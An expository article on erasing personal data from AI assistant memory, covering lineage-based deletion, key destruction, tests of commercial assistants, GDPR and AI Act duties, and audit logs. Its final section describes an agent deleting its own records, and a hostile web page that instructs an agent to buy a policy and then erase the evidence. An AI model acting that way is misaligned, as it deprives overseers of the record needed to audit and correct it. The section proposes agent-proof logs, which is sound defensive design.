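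A second, more informative experiment varied which of each code's three parts (a region, a word and a number) stayed in memory. The ranges cover two sets of 104 profiles.

| What stayed in memory | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B | Phi-3-medium |
|---|---|---|---|
| The complete code | 54–59% | 72–100% | 96–97% |
| All three parts, in separate records | 62–82% | 86–99% | 92% |
| Two parts, without the number | 0% | 0% | 0% |
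| Nothing derived from the deleted message | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The models reassembled the code in 62% to 99% of cases, although the full string wasn't in memory. A system that checks a deletion by searching for the deleted text would have found nothing. When the number was missing, the models couldn't give the complete code, but each surviving part still appeared in 66% to 100% of cases. Similarly, an appointment with a neurologist, the name of a drug and a note about driving restrictions could together reveal Ana's epilepsy, even if no record names it.

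That inference would be harder than the one in the experiment, where the parts had labels and a public rule specified how to combine them. In the main test, Qwen never reassembled a code whose parts were scattered across background records.

Deletion tests can also give false reassurance. In one setup, the prompt asked the model to put its answer in one field, but the scoring program read another. Mistral and Phi-3 scored zero for recovery, although their replies contained the code in 77 and 78 of 104 cases, respectively. An auditor who sees a score of zero should read some of the replies.

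A deleted fact can also return to the store if the assistant answers a question from s1 and then saves its answer. In one set, Qwen revealed 76 codes during the test. In a fresh session, it revealed all 76 again if the agent had saved its answers, and 64 if it hadn't. Saving made little consistent difference for Mistral and Phi-3.

The researchers tried to prevent this with a filter. When the system deletes a secret, it keeps a fingerprint, which is a value calculated from the exact text and a secret key, and rejects any new record with the same fingerprint. The filter stopped the agent from saving the code again, but it did not remove the copy in the summary, and a paraphrase would get past it. If the deleted fact is guessable, such as a diagnosis, the fingerprint also preserves some information about it, since anyone with the key can test likely values against the fingerprint.

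Retiring or rebuilding every summary linked to the deleted message reduced recovery to zero. The benchmark's design made this result almost inevitable, because its lineage was complete and correct. The experiments do not establish how well the method works with partial lineage, larger models or secrets in natural language.

### Deletion in five commercial assistants

Users of commercial assistants can't inspect the lineage and have to rely on the delete button. In *FORGETMENOT*, Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026) tested how well it works in ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and Replika. They invented two people with 83 personal details each, used free accounts to share those details in ordinary conversations in June and July 2026, and then questioned the assistants. In a second version, the user pasted in documents that contained words such as "remember" and then made an unrelated request for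 help with the text.

The researchers questioned the assistants after deleting the chat history but keeping saved memories, and again 48 hours after deleting both. In the table, "stored" is the share of the 83 details that appeared in the assistant's memory list or that the assistant revealed at least once when asked. "Visible" is the share that appeared in the memory list. The last three columns give the share of replies to direct questions that revealed the detail. The figures in the last column come from pasted documents, and those in the other four come from ordinary conversations.

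| Assistant | Stored | Visible | Revealed with saved memories | Revealed after full deletion | After full deletion, pasted text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 80.7% | 39.8% | 35.0% | 26.7% | 28.3% |
| Gemini | 33.7% | 0% | 10.3% | 0.0% | 7.9% |
| Copilot | 39.8% | 0% | 24.8% | 23.8% | 1.9% |
| Claude | 31.3% | 25.3% | 10.1% | 0.6% | 5.0% |
| Replika | about 59% | 38.6% | about 26% | 13.4% | 17.8% |

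(The approximate values for Replika follow from the published averages.)

Users can't single out a record for deletion if they can't see it. ChatGPT's memory list showed about half of what it had stored, while Gemini and Copilot showed none of what they had stored. A Gemini or Copilot user would therefore have to delete everything to remove one detail.

After full deletion, every assistant still revealed something in at least one version of the test. ChatGPT's replies mentioned a visa approval, a bowel disease and a history of harassment. Replika revealed mental health details in about 69% of its replies to questions about mental health.

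Some of the answers counted in these figures may be lucky guesses rather than information that survived deletion. Jarin and colleagues gave their fictional people unusual details to make such guesses less likely, but some items, such as relationship status, are easy to guess. They don't report testing matched accounts that never received the details, which would have shown how many answers were guesses. A visa approval or a rare disease is harder to guess, so at least some of the deleted information probably survived.

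Copilot's results are hard to interpret because deletion hardly changed its answers after ordinary conversations (24.8% to 23.8%) but removed nearly everything after pasted text (33.3% to 1.9%). The delete button presumably works the same way in both cases, so the difference may come more from timing or particular accounts. Gemini's option for deleting saved memories was unavailable, so the study tested only the deletion of its activity history. The study is good evidence that deletion can fail, but it used two fictional people and a 48-hour wait, which makes it a weak basis for ranking the companies.

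Deleting a memory can't remove details from an email that has already reached someone else's mailbox. In another test, Gemini wrote emails to an outside recipient with all memory switched on and nothing deleted. Stored details that nobody had mentioned in the conversation reached the recipient in 31.9% of the attempts, and 59 of the 83 details did so at least once. The leaked details included a home address and a miscarriage. The prompts were designed to draw such details out, so everyday use would probably leak less.

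### Rebuilding memory as if the record had never existed

The strictest standard for deletion is that the agent should end up in the state it would be in if the record had never existed. For a memory store, this means removing r4 and rerunning the memory system on everything else. Ramesh tested the idea on a different kind of memory, the numbers a language model calculates while it reads a conversation.

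For each piece of text, the model computes vectors called keys and values, which it stores so that it doesn't have to process the text again. Ramesh modified Gemma 3 so that each exchange has an identifiable set of these vectors. To forget an exchange, the system excludes its vectors and recalculates the weights of the remaining ones. But the model computed the later vectors with the exchange still in context, so some of its influence may remain in them. Rebuilding avoids this by having the model process the conversation again without the exchange.

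Ramesh compared both methods with telling the model to forget, using 96 long histories. The model gave the deleted answer in 54 histories when told to forget, 15 after the edit, and 13 after the rebuild. Most of the 15 are therefore not residue, because the model can also find the answer in the remaining text or guess it from general knowledge. The difference of two histories is too small to show whether editing leaks more than rebuilding.

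More sensitive tests did find a trace. An attacker who could read the probabilities of the answer's words tried to tell an edited memory from one that had never held the record. The attacker scored between 0.53 and 0.73 for each of 16 records, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is certainty.

In an earlier pilot with 16 histories, editing also made the deleted answer too unlikely. The answer scored 1.75 nats per token lower than in a model that had never stored the exchange, or about one-sixth of the probability per token. An attacker can look for an unusually low probability as well as an unusually high one.

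For now, rebuilding is cleaner than editing and no slower. The version of editing that Ramesh timed took about 25 seconds, as long as rebuilding the modified model and about 36 times as long as rebuilding the original one. Ramesh attributes some of the slowness to an implementation that recalculates everything, including parts the deletion doesn't affect.

A rebuilt memory can still retain deleted information, because the model reads the remaining text unchanged. If the assistant mentioned Ana's medicine in a later reply, the rebuilt memory will contain it again. To restore the memory to what it would have been without r4, the system would also have to regenerate the later replies, or at least find and delete those that repeat information from r4.

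### Destroying keys along the lineage

Neither rebuilding nor deleting along the lineage removes data from old backups. Destroying an encryption key makes every copy of the text encrypted with it unreadable, including those in backups. But if each record has its own key, destroying the key to r4 leaves s1 readable.

Linera, the system that Ameur and colleagues built, makes the key to a derived record depend on the keys to its parents:

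key(s1) = H(key(r1), key(r2), key(r3), key(r4), own(s1))

H is a one-way function, so nobody can work out its inputs from its output. Without the key to r4, nobody can calculate the key to s1, or to any profile written from s1. These records and their backups become unreadable together, so the system doesn't have to find them. The value own(s1) belongs to s1 alone, which lets the system forget s1 without losing r1 to r4.

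The system derives the keys to raw records from one master secret, and it has to destroy one key while keeping the rest. The keys are the leaves of a binary tree with the master secret at its root, and a one-way function turns each node into two further nodes. With eight records, the tree has three levels below the master secret. To forget one record, the system discards the master secret, that record's key and every node between them. It keeps the three nodes that branch off this path, which still yield the keys to four, two and one of the other records. Linera's real tree has 32 levels, so each deletion adds at most 32 small nodes to what the system must store.

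Embeddings need extra care because the system searches them in groups. Linera encrypts each group with a key that depends on all its members. When one member is deleted, Linera rebuilds the group without it, and old copies of the group become unreadable.

To test this, Ameur and colleagues gave an attacker every file and all current keys after the deletion. The table counts a secret as recovered if the attacker could read it, identify it from its embedding, or find its topic in a record written from it. The last two rows compare the two rules for identifying a record's parents. The selective rule picks the three closest records, and the sound rule includes the model's whole context.

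| Deletion method | Recovered, 1.5B writer (of 35) | Records erased, 1.5B writer | Recovered, 7B writer (of 71) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary deletion | 35 | 35 | 70 |
| A separate key for each record | 22 | 35 | 67 |
| Linera, selective parents | 3 | 56 | 13 |
| Linera, sound parents | 0 | 526 | 0 |

After ordinary deletion, all the secrets written by the smaller model remained in the raw bytes of the database files. For 26 of the 35 secrets, the attacker could use the leftover embeddings alone to pick out the true sentence among 100 similar ones. Separate keys solved the problem of leftover bytes but not of copies the model had made, and the larger model made more copies.

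The guarantee holds only if nobody copied the master secret before the deletion. A backup that includes an old master secret would make the forgotten records readable again. Linera lets a company erase one small secret, which it can keep in dedicated hardware. This is easier than erasing every copy of a record.

No storage scheme can remove a fact from the model's weights, from a copy that left the system earlier, or from another message in which Ana also stated it. Linera also stores the lineage unencrypted, so a thief can see that somebody deleted a record and that the agent had written other records from it, but not what the deleted record contained.

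### The cost in lost memories

With sound parents, the smaller writer's store lost 526 records to forget 35 messages. Ameur and colleagues explain this with a simple formula. If users forget a random share p of all messages, a memory built from f messages survives only if none of them is among those forgotten, which has the probability

(1 − p)^f

Suppose users ask the agent to forget 5% of messages, and a memory survives only if all its source messages do. A memory built from four messages survives with probability 0.95⁴, or about 0.81. One built from 100 messages survives with probability 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.006, so almost all such memories disappear.

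A memory can easily depend on 100 messages. If the model sees an earlier summary while writing a new one, the new summary also depends on every message behind the earlier one. The table compares two ways of running the same 7-billion-parameter model: summarising whole sessions with earlier summaries in view, and extracting facts from four messages at a time without seeing earlier memories. The answer score is F1, out of 100, and covers only questions whose evidence survived.

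| | Whole sessions | Four messages at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Messages behind each memory, on average | 181.5 | 3.8 |
| Derived memories lost when users forget 1% | 73.0% | 3.8% |
| Derived memories lost when users forget 10% | 99.6% | 32.7% |
| Answer score, nothing forgotten | 27.8 | 31.8 |
| Answer score, 1% forgotten | 13.8 | 30.7 |
| Answer score, 1% forgotten, lost memories rewritten | 27.9 | 31.8 |
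| Answer score, 10% forgotten, lost memories rewritten | 27.3 | 31.9 |

Deletion therefore takes much less work when the model writes from small windows, and in this test small windows also gave better answers. But these models are small, and a stronger one may lose less when it summarises a long session. Small windows also make the model copy secrets more often (68 of 71, compared with 60 for whole sessions), so they reduce privacy unless the system deletes along the lineage.

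The formula assumes that users choose at random which messages to have forgotten. Ana is more likely to ask the assistant to forget several messages from one conversation about her health. Those messages mostly contribute to the same few memories, so a real store would probably lose less than the formula predicts for the same number of deletions.

Adding Linera to existing software can cause a deletion to remove most of the stored memories. Mem0 shows the model the last ten messages each time it extracts facts, so a forgotten message becomes a parent of nearly every memory that follows. When Ameur and colleagues added Linera to Mem0 and repeated the two deletion tests, only 1 of 11 memories survived the short test and 3 of 130 survived the long one.

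Rewriting the lost memories repairs most of this damage. After users had deleted 1% of messages, the 7-billion-parameter model rewrote the memories of 169 sessions in 19 minutes on one graphics processor. For Ana, the system would rewrite s1 from r1, r2 and r3, keeping her move and her trip but leaving out her medicine. This works only if the store still has those raw records. If it discarded them after writing s1, as many merging systems do, removing the medicine completely also means losing Ana's address.

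## Erasure duties against the need for an audit trail

Erasing a record completely can also erase the explanation for something the agent did. Suppose that on 20 June Ana's assistant compares health insurance policies and, because of r4, the record of her epilepsy medicine, buys an expensive one that covers neurological treatment. In August she has r4 erased. The following March she complains that the policy costs too much, and the company that runs the assistant has to find out why the assistant chose it.

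Complete lineage makes this conflict sharper. In *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind*, Ohrimenko (2026) proposes that a system deleting a message should also delete everything derived from it, directly or indirectly, under the sound rule. That rule counts everything in the model's context as a source. The assistant had r4 in its context when it explained its choice to Ana, so deleting r4 would also delete the explanation. Ohrimenko adds that an application or its user may decide to keep some of the replies the rule would delete.

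Two of the five properties that Ding and colleagues say a persistent store should preserve conflict here. Deletions should reach everything derived from a record, but provenance should survive. They also want outside commitments, such as a purchase, to stay traceable to the record that authorised them. Once r4 is deleted, the insurance purchase can no longer be traced to it.

### What the GDPR requires

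The European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, exempts purely personal or household activities, so it probably wouldn't apply if Ana ran an agent for herself on her own laptop. A company that offers her an assistant normally counts as a "controller", meaning it decides why and how to process her data. Several of a controller's duties affect how it manages a memory store.

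| Article | Duty | Example from Ana's records |
|---|---|---|
| 5(1)(d), accuracy | Take every reasonable step to correct or erase inaccurate data | Correct or erase a wrong guess that Ana is vegetarian |
| 5(1)(e), storage limitation | Keep identifiable data no longer than its purpose requires | Remove r2, her week in Berlin, once it has no further use |
| 5(2), accountability | Be able to demonstrate compliance | Show how the company handled her deletion request |
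| 15, access | Provide a copy, with its purposes, recipients and expected storage period | Include s1 and profile lines as well as her own messages |
| 16, rectification | Correct or complete data on request | Add to r1 that she has left Lisbon |
| 17, erasure | Erase data on request if one of six grounds applies | Erase r4 |
| 19, notification | Tell recipients about a correction or erasure, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort | Tell the insurer, if the assistant passed on r4 |

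r4 is health data, which a company may process only under specific exceptions, such as explicit consent. If the company relied on consent, Ana can withdraw it at any time. She can then demand erasure, provided that no other legal ground covers the data. Her withdrawal doesn't make the June decision unlawful in retrospect. But the company must be able to demonstrate that she had consented, so it has a reason to keep some evidence about a record that it may no longer hold.

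The accountability duty requires the company to show that it follows the data protection principles, not to preserve every input to every decision. It therefore supports keeping proof that the company erased r4, but gives little reason to keep the text itself.

If the purchase counts as a solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects, Article 15 also entitles Ana to meaningful information about the logic involved. In July the company could have included r4 in its answer. By March it can only describe what it still has, so Ana may need evidence that was erased at her own request.

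Article 17(3) limits the right to erasure. A company may keep data to the extent that it needs them for one of these reasons:

- freedom of expression and information
- an obligation under EU or member-state law, or a task in the public interest
- public health
- archiving in the public interest, research or statistics, if erasure would seriously impair them
- legal claims

The legal-claims exception matters most for Ana. If she had already complained in August, it could plausibly cover r4 and the record of the decision. It would be harder to invoke if the company only feared a complaint. The words "to the extent" also limit what the company can keep, so a dispute over the insurance wouldn't justify leaving r4 in the profile that the assistant uses to recommend restaurants.

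Article 18 offers an option between normal use and erasure, called restriction of processing. The company may store restricted data but otherwise use them only with Ana's consent, for legal claims, to protect somebody else's rights, or for important public interests. In a memory store, restriction looks much like retirement with tight access rules. Ana can ask for restriction if the company no longer needs r4 but she needs it for a legal claim. An assistant with good lineage records could tell her in August that r4 influenced a policy she still holds, and offer her either erasure or restriction.

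California's Consumer Privacy Act also lets residents require a business to delete personal information it collected from them, with exceptions that include legal obligations. The business may keep a confidential record of the request, so the statute itself allows something like a tombstone.

### Log retention under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires some companies to keep logs, but only for systems it classes as high-risk. These include systems that assess risks and set prices for life and health insurance, such as the insurer's pricing system, but probably not an assistant that shops for Ana.

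Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. According to Claw Times, the logs should help identify risks and substantial modifications, support monitoring after the system goes on sale, and let the organisation using it monitor its operation. The Act does not prescribe a format or particular fields.

Article 19 of the EU AI Act, which appears in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, requires providers to keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. The European Commission's *Article 26* sets the same minimum for deployers, the organisations that use the system. *AI logging under the EU AI Act*, from datenschutz notizen, describes retention as a shared duty in which each party keeps the logs it controls. Both articles apply these retention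 rules unless other EU or national law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise.

These provisions leave less conflict between erasure and logging than their subject suggests. The Act doesn't dictate a log's fields, so a log can identify r4 by a number and omit its text. The six-month minimum would run out in December, three months before Ana complains, so a company that kept its logs only that long would have lost them even if she had never asked for erasure. A longer period seems more suitable for a one-year policy.

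The AI Act's high-risk duties don't apply yet. Negotiators provisionally agreed on 7 May 2026 to amend the Act, according to Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026). The National Law Review reported in July that the amendment had entered into force and had moved the duties to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as insurance pricing, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

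A separate proposal to amend the GDPR had made less progress by June. Noerr's *Digital Omnibus AI is nearing the finish line* reports that the European Commission and the Council differ substantially, particularly over the definition of personal data. The Commission wants a relative test, under which whether data identify somebody depends on who holds them. A log of record numbers might then be personal data for the company, which can look the numbers up, but not for an outside auditor who can't.

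### A court order to keep deleted chats

A lawsuit can also stop a company from deleting data. The New York Times and other news organisations are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, and they wanted its chat logs as evidence. In January 2025 the magistrate judge refused to order OpenAI to preserve all its logs, but she asked whether it could separate or anonymise the chats of users who had requested deletion. OpenAI didn't commit to doing so in its later answers.

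On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve and separate all output logs that it would otherwise delete, in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*. The order expressly included logs that users had asked OpenAI to delete or that privacy laws might require it to delete. OpenAI asked her to reconsider, and she refused within days. Maatman, Donoho and Ryan explain in *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights* that she considered it too early to weigh the order's burden against its benefit.

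According to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), the order covered ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans and most business customers who use its API. It didn't cover the Enterprise and Edu plans, or business customers with a zero-retention agreement, whose prompts and answers OpenAI never stores. For everyone covered, the order suspended OpenAI's usual practice of removing deleted chats within 30 days. OpenAI kept the chats in a separate system that only a small legal and security team could open.

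In August the judge approved a plan for OpenAI to sample some of the chats marked for deletion, after which the parties would discuss the order again, according to MLex's *OpenAI, news outlets' plan to sample chat data approved by US judge* (2025). The two sides then agreed to end the general preservation duty as of 26 September, in the US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025). OpenAI must still keep the logs it had already separated, except those from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It must also keep preserving logs from accounts linked to a list of web domains, wherever the requests come from.

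The order therefore delayed erasure by a few months for somebody in Portugal who deleted a chat in June 2025, while a chat deleted then in the United States may still exist. In effect, the order turned erasure into retirement. It names output logs and doesn't mention saved memories, but a reply that repeats a remembered fact is an output. The order can't explain why Jarin and colleagues recovered deleted details from ChatGPT, because the general duty had ended months before their tests began in June 2026.

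An order from a US court isn't an obligation under EU or member-state law, so under Article 17(3) a company would have to rely on the exception for legal claims to justify keeping European data. Maatman and colleagues attribute the final agreement's exclusion of European data to privacy compliance.

Data that a company retains may reach other people. Lee (2026), in *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit*, reports that a district judge upheld an order for OpenAI to hand over 20 million chat logs, a sample from the tens of billions it had kept. The judge accepted that users had sincere privacy interests and found that three safeguards protected those interests: sampling, the removal of identifying details, and a protective order governing how the parties handle evidence.

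In July 2026 the news organisations accused OpenAI of deleting conversation logs and asked for sanctions (Moreno, 2026, *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*). In August OpenAI denied that it had violated a preservation order (Moreno, 2026, *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL*).

Maatman and colleagues advise companies to build controls that can pause deletion for particular users, regions or products. Memory stores need these controls too, because without them a dispute over one customer's insurance could force the company to suspend deletion for everyone.

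### What users can see and change

In practice, Ana's rights depend on the product's controls. Ohrimenko compared the deletion controls in three assistants and tried an example conversation with each.

| Assistant | What the user can delete | What happened in the example |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Whole conversations and saved memories, but not single messages | A fact came back in the next exchange after the user asked ChatGPT to forget it |
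| Copilot | Whole conversations and single saved facts | Copilot referred to a fact that the user had removed from saved memories but that remained in the chat |
| Gemini | Whole conversations and single prompts | Later replies still implied the deleted fact |

These examples show that each failure can happen, but not how often. When a ChatGPT or Copilot user deletes only a memory, the chat it came from remains. Gemini has a different problem, because replies based on a message remain after the user removes it.

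Gemini has since added a more detailed control, according to Engadget's *You can now see and edit what Google Gemini remembers about you*. Paid subscribers in the United States can open a summary of what Gemini has learned about them. They can rewrite or delete any line, or type an instruction to change the summary. (Jarin and colleagues used free accounts, which may be why they found no visible memories in Gemini.) Switching memory off stops Gemini from saving new facts but doesn't delete the old ones. To delete the conversations behind the summary, users have to go to a separate activity menu.

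Gemini also keeps a history of changes to the memory and when they were made. This history could help with the insurance complaint by showing that a line about epilepsy was present in June and gone in August. But if it keeps the old wording, it is another copy of the information Ana wanted removed. If it keeps only the times, it shows that the memory changed but not what it contained when the assistant bought the policy.

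### What each kind of trail can prove

A company can keep different amounts of evidence after Ana's request.

| What the company keeps | What an auditor can prove in March | Personal data left |
|---|---|---|
| Full history, with r4 retired | The assistant had r4 in its context, and what r4 contained | All of r4 |
| A tombstone for r4 | A record with this number existed until August | That Ana deleted something, and when |
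| A log without content | The assistant had record r4 in its context when it bought the policy | Her choice of policy, which hints at her condition |
| A hash of r4 (a short value calculated from its text) | Whether a text that somebody produces matches r4 | A value that others can use to test guesses |
| A separate restricted archive | The same as with full history | All of r4, for a few people and a limited time |

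Kumiho, a system that Nguyen and colleagues describe, takes the first approach. It never changes old revisions and uses movable tags to mark the current one. Ordinary searches leave out deprecated memories, but an auditor can ask for them. Like any form of retirement, this suits r1 but doesn't satisfy a request to erase r4.

SurrealDB's *Forgetting memories* explains how developers can either retire or permanently remove records in the company's agent memory, depending on the request. By default, "forget" retires the matching records, and an auditor can still see what the system retired and when. Adding the "purge" option permanently removes the matching facts, along with their earlier versions, their relations and the linked parts of conversations. The system's activity trace may still record who made the request, when, and for which operation, but without the deleted content. The documentation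 advises developers to plan how long they keep this trace as well.

SurrealDB's users describe in ordinary language what the system should forget, and the system finds records with a similar meaning. A preview shows how many records match, but Ana couldn't tell from that number whether a search for her epilepsy medicine had also matched a note about her hay fever tablets. Since nobody can undo a purge, a list of the matches would be more useful. A purge also covers only records already in the store, so the system may save the same fact again if Ana mentions it later.

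For r4, the best default is probably a tombstone and a log without content. Together they prove that when the assistant bought the policy, its context included a record that Ana later deleted. An auditor would learn more if the log entry were labeled "health", but the label would also preserve the fact that the company held health information about her. Once a specific claim or legal duty exists, it makes sense to use a restricted archive with an end date and a short list of people who may open it.

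Under this default, the company may be unable to defend the assistant's choice. That seems acceptable when Ana both deleted the evidence and made the complaint, but less so when someone else starts the dispute. For example, if the insurer accuses her of concealing her epilepsy, a record that she had told her assistant about it might have helped her.

A full history shows that the model had r4 available, along with perhaps dozens of other records, but it doesn't prove that r4 caused the choice. An auditor could test this by repeating the task several times with r4 and several times without it. If the assistant picked the expensive policy in nine of ten runs with r4 and one of ten without it, that would be strong evidence that r4 caused the choice. But this test needs r4, the other records, the policies on offer in June and the same version of the model. A company could run the test at the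 time of an important decision and keep only the result, but the result would still reveal personal information if it identified r4 as a health record.

### Why a hash of a phone number is weak

A hash function always gives the same value for the same text. Like the function behind Linera's keys, it works in only one direction. A log could therefore hold the hash of r4 instead of its text. If Ana later produced her original message, an auditor could hash it and compare the two values.

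If there are few possible texts, an attacker can hash each one and compare it with the logged hash, without reversing the function. Suppose the log contains the hash of a nine-digit phone number. There are at most one billion such numbers, so an ordinary laptop computing 10 million hashes per second can try them all in 100 seconds. Portuguese mobile numbers begin with 9, so finding Ana's takes at most 10 seconds. A longer hash wouldn't help, because the number of possible phone numbers would be the same.

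Health facts can be even easier to guess. If the system stores them in a fixed form, such as (Ana, takes medicine for, epilepsy), an attacker only has to try a list of a few thousand conditions. A fact stored as a free-form sentence is harder to guess because the attacker has to match its exact wording.

Adding a secret random value to the text before hashing solves most of this problem. Cryptographers call the resulting hash a commitment. The system keeps the value beside r4, outside the log, and gives Ana a copy with her message. When it erases r4, it erases the value too. An attacker who suspects epilepsy can then no longer test the guess, because a 128-bit random value has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possibilities. Ana can still prove what r4 contained if she kept her copy, but the company can't prove it without her.

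A single secret key for all records, like the one used to make Saleh and colleagues' fingerprints, works less well because the company has to keep it for the records that remain. The GDPR calls data "pseudonymised" when linking them to a person requires separately held information. Pseudonymised data are still personal data, so replacing Ana's name with a code doesn't exempt the log from the GDPR.

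Hashes can also reveal tampering. If every log entry includes the hash of the entry before it, changing or removing one entry means that the hash stored in the next no longer matches. The entries should contain commitments and record numbers but not the text of memories, so that the company can erase r4 without breaking the chain of hashes. Somebody must also keep a copy of the latest hash elsewhere, because a person who controls the whole log could otherwise alter an entry and recalculate every hash after it.

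### When an agent can delete its own records

An agent that manages its own memory can delete records without a user's request. If the assistant had removed r4 during a routine clean-up in July, the company would face the same gap in March, even if the assistant had not intended to deceive anyone. A hostile web page could also instruct the agent to buy a particular policy and then delete its record of the page, removing the evidence of the attack.

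A complete ban on deletion would preserve an agent's mistakes along with the evidence. Agents need to correct mistakes and remove duplicates, and users expect "forget that" to work in the middle of a conversation. In Zhang and colleagues' puzzle tests, an agent that could add and delete lessons did better than one that could only add them.

Permissions offer more precise control. SurrealDB requires a separate permission for every "forget" operation, so a program with only read and write access can't perform one. A developer could give the agent read and write access and reserve deletion for the part of the application that handles confirmed user requests. The agent could still replace r4 with a newer record, but the system would keep the old version by default. The drawback is that Ana would have to confirm her request outside the conversation.

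A good compromise is to let the agent edit its working memory but have the program around the model keep a log that the agent can't write to. In Ana's case, it could work like this:

1. On 20 June the program logs the numbers of the records in the model's context, the version of the model and the policy it bought.
2. If the agent deletes r4 on its own initiative, the program logs the deletion and holds the text for 30 days, so that a person can review and restore it.
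3. If Ana requests the deletion, the program skips the waiting period and keeps only the log entry, unless a legal duty requires more.

When a separate program keeps the log, the agent can neither remove an entry nor add a misleading one, provided it can't write to the log itself. A coding agent that can run commands might edit the log file directly, so the log belongs on another machine or under an account the agent can't use. The log also omits anything the agent does through a channel the program doesn't monitor. If the log includes the agent's explanation of a choice, that explanation is only text from the model and may not match what determined the choice.

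The log contains personal data even without the text of r4, so somebody must be able to delete from it. That power should belong to a person or a separate service that the agent can't instruct. Each deletion should leave an entry with a time and a record number but no text.
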